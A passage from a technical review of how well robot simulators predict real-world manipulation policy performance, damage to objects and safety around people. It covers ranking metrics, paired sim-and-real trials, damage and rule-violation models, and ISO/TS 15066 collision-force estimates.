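Li and colleagues also had to match the simulator's camera image to the real one. They took a frame from a video of the real scene, erased the robot and the objects, and overlaid simulated ones on the remaining background. They also projected photographs of real objects onto the simulated ones and recoloured the robot arm. On the drawer tasks, the average gap between real and simulated success rates was 27 percentage points with no matching and 14 with all of it. But with a real background, a matched drawer and an unmatched arm, the gap was 25 points, and the simulator ranked the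 three test policies less accurately than with no matching. The researchers suspect that policies perform poorly when parts of the image don't match each other.

A pasted background works only while the camera stays still, so it can't be used to test most recent generalist policies, which use a camera on the robot's wrist. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) solves this by rebuilding the scene in three dimensions. A user films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view to give the scale. A program then represents the scene as many small coloured disks and adjusts their positions, sizes, colours and transparency until images rendered from them match the video. This technique, called Gaussian splatting, can show the scene from any angle, including that of a moving wrist camera.

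The program also extracts solid surfaces, which Isaac Sim uses to compute collisions. The user scans the robot once, and the disks from that scan then move with the robot's joints. A generative model turns photographs of objects into 3D models. A new scene takes less than 20 minutes of human work and usually less than an hour in total.

These scenes look convincing to people, but at first, tests in them ranked policies poorly. To find out why, the team mixed real and simulated parts in the same rollout. The performance of the policy π0-FAST fell by about 25 per cent across three tasks when it was given simulated images while controlling a real arm, but didn't fall when it was given real images and the arm's motion was simulated. The problem therefore came mostly from the simulated images, perhaps because of slight differences in lighting or missing shadows.

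The team therefore trains each policy a little further before the test, on a mixture of 90 per cent real data and 10 per cent simulated demonstrations. The roughly 350 demonstrations come from 15 other scenes with other objects, so a policy can adapt to the simulator's appearance without training on the test itself. Too much of this training makes the predictions worse again. It also means that the simulated score is for a slightly altered copy of the policy that people would deploy.

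### Two measures of agreement

Let R_i be the real success rate of policy i and S_i its simulated one, with R̄ and S̄ the averages over all the policies. The Pearson correlation is

r = Σ_i (R_i − R̄)(S_i − S̄) / √[ Σ_i (R_i − R̄)² · Σ_i (S_i − S̄)² ].

The Pearson correlation coefficient equals 1 when real scores plotted against simulated scores lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 when the two have no linear relation. Any rising line gives a coefficient of 1, even one where every simulated score is 20 points too high.

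Li and colleagues added a measure of ranking, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes all the others that the simulator places on the wrong side of it and finds the largest real difference among those pairs. It then averages these differences over the N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j ( |R_i − R_j| · v_ij ),

where v_ij is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0. Confusing two policies that are almost equally good costs very little, which is sensible, because a few lucky rollouts could have reversed them in the real trials too.

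Suppose five policies succeed in 20, 40, 50, 70 and 80 per cent of rollouts on the real robot, and in 40, 55, 65, 80 and 90 per cent in the simulator. The simulator ranks them correctly, so the rank violation is 0, and the correlation (r) is 0.999. Yet it overestimates every success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. For the best policy, it predicts a failure rate of 10 per cent, half the real rate.

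Now swap the simulated scores of the third and fourth policies. The third really succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the fourth 70, so each has a violation of 0.2 and the others have none:

MMRV = (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 5 = 0.08.

The correlation falls to 0.84. A developer choosing between these two policies would now pick the one that fails half the time, even though the correlation is still fairly high.

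### What the paired trials found

Li and colleagues compared real and simulated results over about 1,500 evaluation episodes. For six policies on one of the two robots, scores in their simulator, SIMPLER, had an average correlation of 0.92 with real scores and a rank violation of 0.056 (lower is better). The policies' action error on held-out recordings predicted real scores much less well, with an average correlation of 0.31 and a rank violation of 0.375.

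Researchers also used SIMPLER to predict a result on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colouring of the robot arm, and another, RT-1-X, was less so. The team then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base's performance again fell more. The experiment is small, but its result is harder to dismiss than a correlation because the simulated result came first.

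PolaRiS was tested on five policies in six scenes, with 600 real rollouts. The first version of the paper reported an average correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores. The conference version, *POLARIS* by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, reports 0.83, comparing the simulated scores with real rollouts of the policies before their extra training. The lowest correlation for any single scene was 0.81. Nearly all the same policies scored between 90 and 95 per cent on the LIBERO benchmark, although some did well on the real robot and others badly. Their LIBERO scores were too close together to show which policies were best.

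Papers on several newer simulators report similar agreement. SimFoundry (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026), which automates scene building, reached a correlation of 0.91 over five policy designs, according to Hickok's *SO-101 Bench* (2026). X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes 44 tasks on simulated arms that stay within millimetres of the real ones when given the same commands. Its correlation of 0.84 comes from one model trained only on real data, so it seems to show whether the same tasks are hard in simulation and on the real robot, rather than whether the simulator can identify the best of several policies.

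| Simulator | How the scene is made | What the comparison covers | Correlation | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | Pasted photographs and retouched objects | Six policies | 0.92 | Rank violation of 0.056 |
| PolaRiS | Video scans | Five policies after brief extra training | 0.83 | Absolute scores still match poorly |
| SimFoundry | Automatic scene generation | Five policy designs | 0.91 | Rank violation of 0.018 |
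| X2Real | Calibrated robots and a large object library | A model trained only on real data | 0.84 | Covers two-armed and mobile robots |
| SO-101 Bench | A scanned room and objects rebuilt from photographs | Five policies trained without real data from the set-up | 0.90 | Simulated scores 9 to 31 points too high |

Hickok also lists RoboLab among the simulators that agree well with reality in their own settings. RoboDojo tests policies in simulation and on real robots, but X Square Robot points out that it includes no explicit analysis of how well the two sets of results agree.

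How well simulator scores predict real-robot scores depends on how well the simulation copies the real scene. In a 2026 comparison cited by Hickok, *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation*, the correlation between the two was 0.90 for carefully authored scenes and 0.51 for a default reconstruction.

### A perfect ranking with every score too high

SO-101 Bench simulates a small 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok ran five policies in the simulator and then on the real arm, using the same 45 object arrangements for both. The real arm was in a room that was new to all five policies. One of the five was an agent that uses a language model to write control code and another of the policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects.

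| Policy | Real successes | Simulated successes | Simulator too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 29 of 45 (64%) | 38 of 45 (84%) | 20 points |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 24 of 45 (53%) | 30 of 45 (67%) | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 25 of 45 (56%) | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 8 of 45 (18%) | 22 of 45 (49%) | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2 | 7 of 45 (16%) | 11 of 45 (24%) | 9 points |

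The simulator ranks the five policies in the same order as the real arm. There are 120 possible orders, so the match is unlikely to be pure luck, although the last two policies differ by only one rollout on the real arm.

One would expect simulated scores to be somewhat too high for policies that trained in the same simulator. Differences between the simulated and real objects also contributed to the gap. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated attempts and three of nine real ones. Hickok had also shrunk many of the larger objects in the simulator to between 0.7 and 0.9 of their real size.

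Policies trained on real data can also score too low in simulation. Octo-Base never succeeded in simulation when the robot arm's appearance was left uncorrected, but it succeeded in 29 per cent of attempts with one of the corrected versions. A simulated score can therefore be too low because the images look wrong or too high because the physics is too easy, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

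### Few policies, far apart, on easy physics

Five or six policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.83 from five policies is compatible with anything from about −0.2 to 0.99 for policies in general. The papers give narrower intervals because they resample the rollouts but keep the same policies. Their intervals account for chance in the trials, but can't show how well the simulator would predict scores for other policies.

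A wide spread of ability among the policies also makes the correlation look better. In the worked example with the swapped scores, r drops from 0.84 to 0.22 when the best and worst policies are removed, though the simulator is as good as before. Three of SIMPLER's six policies were RT-1 at different stages of training, and almost any working simulator would rank the barely trained version near the bottom. Developers more often want to compare two versions that are a few points apart.

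The choice of tasks also favours the simulators. Li and colleagues chose mostly rigid objects because simulators handle them reasonably well, and PolaRiS and SO-101 Bench also stick to rigid objects. This helps explain why SIMPLER gave similar results in two physics engines, and why PolaRiS lost nothing when simulated motion replaced real motion. Neither finding is strong evidence about tasks with soft objects, such as folding a towel. A 2025 study by Zhang, Sha and colleagues used Gaussian splatting to simulate soft objects, but Jain and colleagues describe its policies as narrow, each trained for a single task and tested in surroundings from its training data.

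PolaRiS scores correlated at 0.98 with those from RoboArena, whose real tasks are far more varied. This is encouraging, but the correlation is based on four policies. Jain and colleagues say their simulator, PolaRiS, covers only a small part of what RoboArena tests.

A better check is to test a simulator on new policies and tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues did this with SIMPLER and two other simulators in *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026). They ran five recent policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 1,115 real rollouts. They also changed the lighting or image quality, moved things around, reworded the instruction, or brought in unfamiliar objects.

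| Where the policies ran | Average correlation with reality | Average rank violation | Change that hurt the policies most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | Moved objects (unfamiliar ones not tested) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.73 | 0.060 | Moved objects |
| REALM | 0.79 | 0.030 | Unfamiliar objects |
| Real robot | – | – | Unfamiliar objects |

The correlation between SIMPLER's simulated scores and real scores was 0.92 in its original evaluation but 0.40 in a later test. The later test used a different robot, policies and tasks, so it doesn't refute the original result. Each of its real scores also came from only about 45 rollouts, so some of the ranking errors may be due to chance. Still, the drop shows that a high correlation in one set-up doesn't guarantee a high correlation in another.

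As with PolaRiS, a little training in the simulator helped. Ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. With twenty, the policies overfit the simulated tasks so much that the simulator was worse at predicting which changes would hurt their performance than with no extra training.

### The right total for the wrong reasons

Scores in VLA-Arena and REALM have similar correlations with scores on the real robot. On the real robot and in REALM, unfamiliar objects lowered scores the most, followed by moved objects. But in VLA-Arena, moving the objects lowered scores by far the most, and unfamiliar objects had a much smaller effect. A team relying on VLA-Arena might therefore spend months on moved objects when unfamiliar ones are the bigger problem.

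Simulated and real scores can also agree even when the outcomes of individual rollouts differ. In Hickok's 225 paired trials, 126 rollouts succeeded in simulation, but only 69 of those (55%) also succeeded on the real arm. Of the 99 that failed in simulation, 89 (90%) also failed on the real arm. Failure in this simulator therefore predicted the real outcome much more reliably than success did.

In a separate comparison, Hickok examined why two GR00T policies failed, one trained and tested on the real arm and the other in simulation. Much the same combinations of task and object type were difficult for both policies, with a correlation of 0.86 across 15 combinations. Both policies mostly failed by placing familiar objects badly, and by badly grasping or misidentifying unfamiliar kinds of object.

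Agreement on single episodes was weaker. The simulated and real outcomes matched in 66 per cent of 906 pairs, compared with about 49 per cent expected by chance at the same success rates. When both policies failed, they failed in the same way less than half the time. Some of the mismatch comes from differences in training data and object positions, so these figures understate the simulator's accuracy. Still, they suggest using simulated failures to identify which kinds of task are hard, and being cautious about drawing conclusions from any single failure.

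A coarse scoring rule can also hide differences between policies. One PolaRiS task tells the robot to scrub a frying pan with a sponge but gives full marks for moving the sponge into the pan. A policy that only drops the sponge there would score the same as one that scrubs, both in the simulator and on the real robot. The correlations in these studies use success or progress scores, so they don't show whether a simulator can predict safety violations on the real robot.

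### Is a correct ranking enough?

Li and colleagues wanted to give developers a quick way to check whether a change had helped, not to reproduce real success rates, and they expected real trials to continue. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much that every score is 15 points too high.

There is some evidence that policies keep their ranking even when errors in the simulator change their scores. When Jain and colleagues varied the simulated masses and friction by up to 20 per cent, and the arm's control settings by up to 10 per cent, every policy did worse, but the correlation stayed at 0.76 or above. When Wang and colleagues replaced a banana with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog, the success rates changed but the policies stayed in the same order.

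A simulator ranks policies most reliably when its errors are about the same for every policy, but often they aren't. In SO-101 Bench, the simulator overestimated π0.5's success rate by 31 percentage points and MolmoAct2's by only 9. A hypothetical policy that succeeded 35 per cent of the time on the real robot, and was also overestimated by 9 points, would score 44 per cent in simulation. It would rank below π0.5, which scored 49 per cent in simulation but only 18 per cent on the real robot. With 45 rollouts each, these gaps are rough estimates. Comparing only versions of a single policy may not avoid the problem. In SIMPLER, a version of RT-1 taken after 15 per cent of its training was among the policies whose success rates changed most between simulation and reality.

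A simulated ranking is a reasonable basis for discarding weak versions of a policy and choosing which to test on the real robot when the gaps between their scores are large, but a poor one for choosing between two good versions a few points apart. The gap needed depends on the simulator, and measuring it requires paired trials, in simulation and on the real robot, with policies similar to those under test.

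For deployment, the success rate itself matters, and a simple correction to the simulated score doesn't reproduce it. Scores in the SO-101 simulator were 21 points too high on average. Subtracting 21 from each would put the language-model agent within a point of its real result, but it would leave GR00T and π0.5 about 10 points too high and MolmoAct2 12 points too low, at around 3 per cent instead of 16. Statistical methods such as SureSim use a small number of real trials to correct simulated scores more carefully.

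## Can a simulator tell when a robot would cause damage?

Objects in most robot simulators can't break, so a policy that slams a door scores the same as one that closes it gently. Scoring rules rarely help, because most check only the final state of the scene. In the dishwasher task that Artificial Analysis gave its simulated humanoid, an attempt succeeds if the dish rests in the rack and the robot's hands are away from it, no matter how hard the dish landed.

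A benchmark that checks only for a goal state can even be wrong about whether the robot completed the task. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes 47 rollouts of a two-mug task that a benchmark had scored as successes. When the researchers let the policy run for one more second, the goal stayed met throughout in only 16 of them. In one rollout, the mug had touched the plate while still in the gripper, and the robot then lifted it again.

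To measure a safe success rate, a tester has to add a program that monitors each rollout for harm caused by the robot. Some of these programs estimate damage from contact forces, and others check whether the rollout broke written rules about what must not happen.

### A health value for every object

*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated object, including the robot, a health value that starts at 100 and reaches 0 when the object is destroyed. An object with several rigid parts, such as a microwave with a door, has the health value of its most damaged part.

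At each time step, the program reads the contact forces on a part and the part's acceleration. It splits each force into a component along the acceleration and a component at right angles to it. The first represents a knock, which changes how the part is moving, and the second represents steady squeezing or pressing. Adding up the sizes of these components over all contacts gives F∥ and F⊥. The load L and the damage d are then

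L = α F∥ + β F⊥

d = Λ · max(L − E, 0),

where α and β set how sensitive the part is to knocks and to squeezing, E is the load it can take unharmed, and Λ is how fast it loses health beyond that. The program subtracts d from the part's health.

For a plate, Balaji and colleagues use α = 1, β = 0.5, E = 50 and Λ = 10. Suppose a robot drops a plate into a sink, and for one time step the forces on it are 48 newtons along the acceleration and 12 across it. The load is 48 + 0.5 × 12 = 54, which is 4 over the threshold, so the plate loses 40 points and has 60 left. Reducing both forces by 10 per cent would lower the load to 48.6 and leave the plate unharmed, while increasing them by 10 per cent would raise the loss to 94 points.

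Heat and liquid damage follow the same pattern. A laptop starts to lose health above 50 degrees, or when more than 20 particles of simulated liquid touch it. Each particle beyond 20 removes 5 health points per step, so a single extra particle would destroy the laptop in 20 steps. The program runs in two simulators, OmniGibson and RoboCasa, but only OmniGibson tracks temperatures and liquids.

### GR00T and the microwave door

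Balaji and colleagues built 32 household tasks, most with a shortcut that reaches the goal but risks damage. They tested GR00T, NVIDIA's generalist policy, without further training.

| Task | Completed | Completed without damage | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave door | 92% | 4% | 34 |
| Turn on a microwave | 92% | 12% | 41 |
| Open a single door | 92% | 32% | 51 |
| Turn on a stove | 88% | 8% | 0.2 |
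| Move an object from counter to microwave | 20% | 20% | 29 |

(The paper gives 30 rollouts per task, but the percentages fit 25, in which case 4 per cent is a single rollout.)

Any loss of health makes a rollout unsafe, including damage to the robot's own parts, so the first row doesn't mean that GR00T wrecked the microwave nearly every time. But an average health of 34 suggests that the damage was more than minor. In the last row, no completed rollout caused damage, but the average health was only 29, so the damage must have happened in the failed attempts.

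The health value can also serve as a training signal. When the team rewarded a policy only for getting a plate to its place, the policy learned to drop the plate because that was quickest. When the team added a penalty for damage, the policy put the plate down gently and completed the task safely in more than 80 per cent of rollouts, up from almost none.

The team trained policies in simulation to put a cereal box on a shelf and to pour water near a laptop, then tested them on a real arm. One version of each policy learned from demonstrations recorded without a display of damage. The other, damage-aware version learned from a set that excluded demonstrations in which an object's health fell below 95. Each version had 10 trials per task. Over both tasks, the damage-aware policies completed 15 of 20 trials and behaved unsafely in 3, while the others completed 14 and behaved unsafely in 15.

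That difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it is good evidence that the health value is useful for training. It is weak evidence that the value predicts breakage, because the team judged safety by eye, counting toppled objects and spills, and did not compare the simulated damage with real damage.

### Thresholds from material tests

People set the damage thresholds in OopsieVerse by hand, and some of the values look odd. A beer bottle has the same threshold as a wineglass, 15, while a wine bottle has 50 and a coffee cup 150. Balaji and colleagues describe the model as an approximation and invite users to adjust it. But the safe success rate depends on these thresholds, so two testers who set different ones for a beer bottle could get different rates from the same rollouts.

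*ManiPhysicsBench* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the damage thresholds from published measurements of materials. The rollout still runs in an ordinary rigid-body simulator, which records where, in which direction and how hard the gripper's two jaws pressed on the object. Afterwards, a separate program builds a mechanical model of the object, such as a thin eggshell, and raises the load at those points until the model cracks or dents. The rollout counts as damaging if the recorded force was higher than that load.

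The team gave ten policies 12 attempts each at moving an egg in the SIMPLER simulator. The policies succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts, but only one of the 120 succeeded without exceeding the egg's threshold. Across the six more delicate objects, the success rate was 48.3 per cent and the safe success rate was 13.5 per cent. The policies nearly always commanded the gripper to open or close fully, probably because training data often record only "open" or "closed". When the team retrained one policy with a suitable grip for each object, its safe success rate rose from 13.9 to 25.0 per cent, but its overall success rate fell from 70.8 to 38.9 per cent.

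Published laboratory tests give these thresholds some support. The eggshell model predicted the loads that broke half-eggshells in those tests to within 8 to 21 per cent. But the method covers only squeezing, so an egg that the robot gripped gently and then dropped would count as intact. The calculated force also depends on the gripper's control settings and on the assumption that its jaws have soft pads. Nobody has yet checked the predictions with a real robot.

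### Rules checked at every step

Force isn't the only thing that matters. If a robot lifts an open jar of beans, it may spill them however gently it grips. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens when. Their rule for the jar is

(on_table W closed) ∧ G (upright ∧ ¬dropped).

G means "always", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". W means "weak until". Here, the jar has to stay on the table until it is closed, but it never has to be closed, so a robot that never touches the jar obeys the rule.

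Before the rollout, software turns each part of the rule into an automaton, a small set of states with fixed transitions between them. The automaton for the first part starts in a state that means "open and on the table". At every step, the simulator outputs whether the jar is on the table and whether it is closed. If the jar closes, the automaton moves to a state in which lifting is allowed. If the jar leaves the table while still open, the automaton moves permanently to a "violated" state. The rollout continues even after a violation, so a robot can break the rule and still complete the task.

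The conditions are simple measurements. A jar no longer counts as upright when it tilts more than 30 degrees, and liquid counts as spilled when more than 15 per cent of its particles have left the container. An object counts as dropped when it reaches the floor. None of the conditions involves force, so a glass that cracks in the gripper violates none of them as long as it stays upright.

Peng and colleagues ran more than 23,000 rollouts on 200 household tasks and variations of them. They tested three policies as released, then fine-tuned those three and a version of GR00T on safe demonstrations. The fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6 to 21 per cent of their successful rollouts.

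The policies as released looked safe, with no violation in 78 to 83 per cent of rollouts, but they almost never completed a task. In between half and four-fifths of those clean rollouts, the robot had not touched any object that mattered to the task. Peng and colleagues therefore separate how often a policy touches something from how often it then breaks a rule:

violation rate = (share of rollouts with contact) × (violation rate among those rollouts).

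| Policy | Touched a task object | Violations when it did | Violations overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, as released | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| π0.5, fine-tuned | 84% | 21% | 18% |
| SmolVLA, as released | 33% | 51% | 17% |
| SmolVLA, fine-tuned | 89% | 42% | 37% |

SmolVLA's contacts with objects became safer, but its overall violation rate more than doubled because it touched things far more often. The version that mostly did nothing would look better if judged by the overall rate alone.

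*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) divides the number of rule violations by the number of opportunities for them. A policy that picks up ten objects, for example, has ten opportunities to lose its grip. On LIBERO's tabletop tasks, more successful policies broke fewer rules per opportunity. On longer kitchen tasks, more successful policies if anything broke more, but only five policies were tested, too few to establish a trend.

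### Simulated and real violations

Peng and colleagues also compared simulated violations with real ones. They ran three of the fine-tuned policies on a real arm and in matching simulated scenes. In one task, the arm had to take an object from among crowded tableware. In the other, it had to clear the way for a drawer and open it. Each policy had 30 rollouts of each task in the usual scene and 30 more with the objects moved or the target recoloured.

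Simulated and real safe success rates had a correlation of 0.88, and the three policies ranked in the same order on both in all four settings. The simulated ranking mostly reflects how well each policy could do the task, rather than how safely it did it. In these simulated scenes, no policy had more than one successful rollout in 30 that broke a rule, so the safe success rate was almost the same as the plain success rate.

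For violations alone, the correlation was 0.09. Each cell of the table shows how many of 30 rollouts had a violation, first in simulation and then in the real world.

| Task and scene | π0.5 | π0 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded table, usual scene | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| Crowded table, altered scene | 0 / 17 | 0 / 20 | 0 / 16 |
| Drawer, usual scene | 6 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 12 / 21 |
| Drawer, altered scene | 4 / 19 | 6 / 14 | 9 / 4 |

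In total, the policies broke a rule in 13 per cent of simulated rollouts and 34 per cent of real ones. In the altered drawer scene, the simulator gave π0.5 the fewest violations and GR00T the most, and the real arm gave the reverse. (GR00T completed only 3 of those 30 real rollouts, so it may have looked safe partly because it did little.)

The crowded table is the most worrying case. In the full simulated benchmark, these three policies touched an object in 2,318 crowded-table rollouts without a violation. The rule of three would put the violation rate below about 1 in 770, but on the real arm, in the altered scene, it was 53 in 90.

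Part of the gap may come from how the team measured violations. The real scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator scored the real rollouts because the automaton needs exact positions that only a simulator provides. The operator may have been stricter than the simulator's rule, which allows objects on the crowded table to tilt by up to 45 degrees. Even so, the simulated rates are not reliable estimates of real ones.

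The simulator was more useful for showing what can go wrong. In both worlds, GR00T sometimes knocked an object over before opening the drawer.

### What calibration against real breakage would require

Even with better thresholds, a simulator could mispredict damage because the forces it computes may be wrong. Peak forces differed between engines in the cube tosses, and in the plate example a 10 per cent error in force is enough to change the result from an unharmed plate to a nearly destroyed one. The predicted damage also depends on the time step, because Balaji and colleagues' equation, as written, subtracts damage once per step regardless of the step's length. Halving the step would therefore double the damage from a steady squeeze.

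Rigid-body simulators also leave out what happens after something breaks. A simulated plate whose health score has reached zero is still whole, so the robot can carry it to the rack. A real plate might fall apart in the gripper and leave shards that could cut someone or jam the dishwasher.

Calibrating a damage model would start with breaking things on purpose. A tester could drop and squeeze many copies of the same plate at different heights and forces, since no two break at exactly the same load, and then repeat every test in the simulator. This would link the simulator's own load L, with whatever errors it contains, to the chance of real breakage:

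P(break) = σ((L − L₅₀)/s).

Here σ is the function that turned ability scores into chances of winning in the RoboArena rankings, L₅₀ is the simulated load at which half the plates break, and s measures how much the plates vary in strength. If L₅₀ were 50 and s were 5, the dropped plate with a load of 54 would have a 69 per cent chance of breaking. A load 10 per cent lower would reduce the chance to 43 per cent, a much gentler change than going from 40 points of damage to none. The fitted values would hold only for that engine, solver and time step. Knocks and squeezes would probably need separate curves.

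The tester would then have to check the predictions on motions not used to fit the model, ideally by having a real policy handle expendable plates. If the model predicts breakage in 10 per cent of rollouts and 10 plates break in 100 real rollouts, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 6 to 17 per cent. A rate of 1 in 10,000 would be much harder to confirm, because it depends on the weakest plates and the hardest knocks, and the tests provide the least data on those.

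## How are people simulated when a robot must be tested around them?

Testers can't injure people to calibrate a model of injury, so they rely heavily on simulated people. A simulated person has to move realistically and react to the robot, and the simulator has to estimate how much a contact would hurt. Few simulators do all of this. Simulators of pedestrians in a hospital corridor, for example, usually count collisions without estimating injury, while injury models usually start at the moment of contact.

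### Walking as a balance of forces

Many simulators move pedestrians with the social force model. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social Force Model for Pedestrian Dynamics*, treated a walking person as a particle that several forces push along. In a simple version, the person's acceleration is

dv/dt = (v₀e − v)/τ + Σ_j A exp(−d_j/B) n_j.

Here v is the person's velocity, v₀ is their preferred speed and e is the direction of their goal. The first term returns them to that speed in roughly time τ. The second pushes them away from each obstacle j, which can be a wall, another person or the robot. The push acts in direction n_j and fades as the distance d_j grows, where A sets its strength and B its reach.

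Suppose a person prefers to walk at 1.3 metres a second, with τ = 0.5 seconds, A = 7 metres per second squared and B = 0.3 metres. When the person is standing still, the pull towards the goal is 1.3/0.5, or 2.6 metres per second squared. An obstacle about 30 centimetres away pushes back equally hard. A simulated person who heads straight for a parked robot therefore gets stuck at that distance, whereas a real person would walk round it.

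These forces represent a person's own motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. *Self-Organization Phenomena in Pedestrian Crowds* introduces the idea by noting that pedestrians are used to the situations they normally face. This assumption is reasonable for commuters in a station but weaker for someone meeting a humanoid for the first time. New simulators, including *IR-SIM* (2026), still use the model.

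### Recordings, scripts and language models

Another approach is to play back the recorded paths of real pedestrians, as the benchmark SocNavBench does. The movement is real, but *HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) points out that the robot's actions have no effect on it. The robot can respond to the people, but someone who would have stepped aside in reality walks into it instead.

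Habitat 3.0, a simulator of home interiors, reuses motion capture more flexibly (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023). A path planner picks a route for each avatar (a simulated person). The avatar turns stiffly towards the next point on the route and repeats one recorded walking cycle until it gets there. To pick something up, it blends stored poses so that its hand follows a straight line to the object.

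In one Habitat test, a robot must find an avatar and follow it at a distance of one to two metres. The avatar takes the shortest route between random points whatever the robot does. A learned policy collided with it in 51 per cent of episodes, and a hand-written program with a map of the home did so in 52 per cent. *Robots Ask the Way* (2026) extends the simulator so that robots can ask avatars for directions. With three avatars walking at full speed, two of the policies tested had collision rates of about 80 per cent. Real people would often step aside, so these figures probably overstate how often such robots would hit someone.

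Other simulators script people's reactions. SEAN 2.0, which runs in the Unity game engine, uses graphs of behaviours to control groups of pedestrians. According to the survey *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), SEAN 2.0 measures collision rate, path efficiency, completed tasks and time spent not moving. *HuNavSim* (2023) gave each simulated person their own reaction to the robot, which could be regular, impassive, surprised, curious, scared or threatening.

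HuNavSim 2.0 adds random variation to the social forces, so the simulated people no longer all respond alike. It also controls them with behaviour trees, which are branching scripts of conditions and actions. In an example from Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues, a warehouse worker notices the robot, walks over to look at it, and later starts a conversation with a colleague.

Writing such scripts takes time, so *GROVE* (Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write them. A user might ask for seven people queuing at a hospital reception desk. The language model selects the relevant parts of the building and writes a behaviour tree for each person. A path planner then adds waypoints, and the social force model moves the people between them. Without the planner, the simulated people often walked into walls.

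GROVE makes it much easier to produce varied scenes, but its developers judged realism by having a vision-language model score the scenes and by inspecting the paths. That is weak evidence that real patients would behave the same way. Benchmarks are also adding more people to each scene. *HA-VLN 2.0* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests navigation among several moving people.

### Simulated partners compared with real ones

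A learned policy can also control the simulated person. In another Habitat test, a robot and an avatar tidy two objects in an unfamiliar home. Puig and colleagues trained one robot policy alongside a single learned partner, and the pair completed 98.5 per cent of tasks. Across a mixed group of ten partners, most of them new to the robot, the same policy completed 51 per cent. A policy trained with three scripted partners completed 72 per cent with that group.

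The team then replaced the simulated partners with 30 people, who steered the avatar with a keyboard and mouse. Efficiency in the table is the pair's speed relative to the partner working alone, so 100 per cent means the robot saved no time.

| Robot policy | Completed with simulated partners | Efficiency with simulated partners | Completed with people | Efficiency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
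| Trained with one partner | 51% | 106% | 100% | 134% |
| Trained with three scripted partners | 72% | 102% | 100% | 123% |

People worked out what the robot was trying to do, changed their own plans and moved out of its way. Puig and colleagues conclude that their simulated partners don't capture how people interact with robots, but can indicate which policy is better. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because only two policies were compared and the difference in completion time between them was not statistically significant with real people. The 21-point gap in completed tasks seen with simulated partners also disappeared. The robot still collided with the avatar in 12 to 13 per cent of episodes, although the people controlling the avatar from a keyboard were in no physical danger and so had less reason to avoid collisions.

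### Feeding, washing and dressing

Robots that provide physical care have to touch people as part of the task. Assistive Gym, an open-source simulator, covers tasks such as feeding, dressing, bed bathing and scratching an itch. Its simulated people have jointed bodies, and each joint can turn only so far. They can stay still or learn to cooperate, for example by moving their head towards a spoon. A policy's score can include penalties for pressing too hard or spilling food.

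RCareWorld models people with different disabilities and ranges of movement in homes laid out for their care. It also represents muscles and soft tissue, which matters when a robot lifts the arm of someone who can't move it themselves.

Training the robot and the simulated person together can make the person too helpful. A simulated patient who has learned to move toward the spoon may hide the robot's poor aim. Assistive Gym's developers later had eight volunteers interact with the simulated robots in virtual reality. Policies trained only with the original simulated people did poorly. Policies retrained with improved body models did significantly better. No robot touched the volunteers, so the study tested movement and cooperation rather than contact force.

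### From arm speed to contact force

To assess the risk of injury, testers mostly use the maximum forces and pressures that ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that work beside people, gives for each region of the body. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard, ISO 10218-2, includes these limits unchanged.

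The specification treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R and moves at speed v, the body part has an effective mass m_H, and its tissue has stiffness k. At the moment of greatest compression both masses move together, and the spring holds the kinetic energy they have lost:

½μv² = F²/(2k), where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

The peak force is therefore

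F = v√(μk).

Suppose a robot arm has 12 kilograms of moving parts and carries a gripper and mug that together weigh 2 kilograms. The specification counts half the moving mass plus the load, so m_R is 8 kilograms. The table shows the force if the arm hits someone at half a metre a second, using body values reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

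| What the arm hits | Effective mass of body part | Stiffness | Peak force | Limit for sustained contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 204 N | 140 N |
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 102 N | 140 N |
| Hand trapped against a table | Cannot recoil | 75 N/mm | 387 N | 140 N |
| Face | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 231 N | 65 N |

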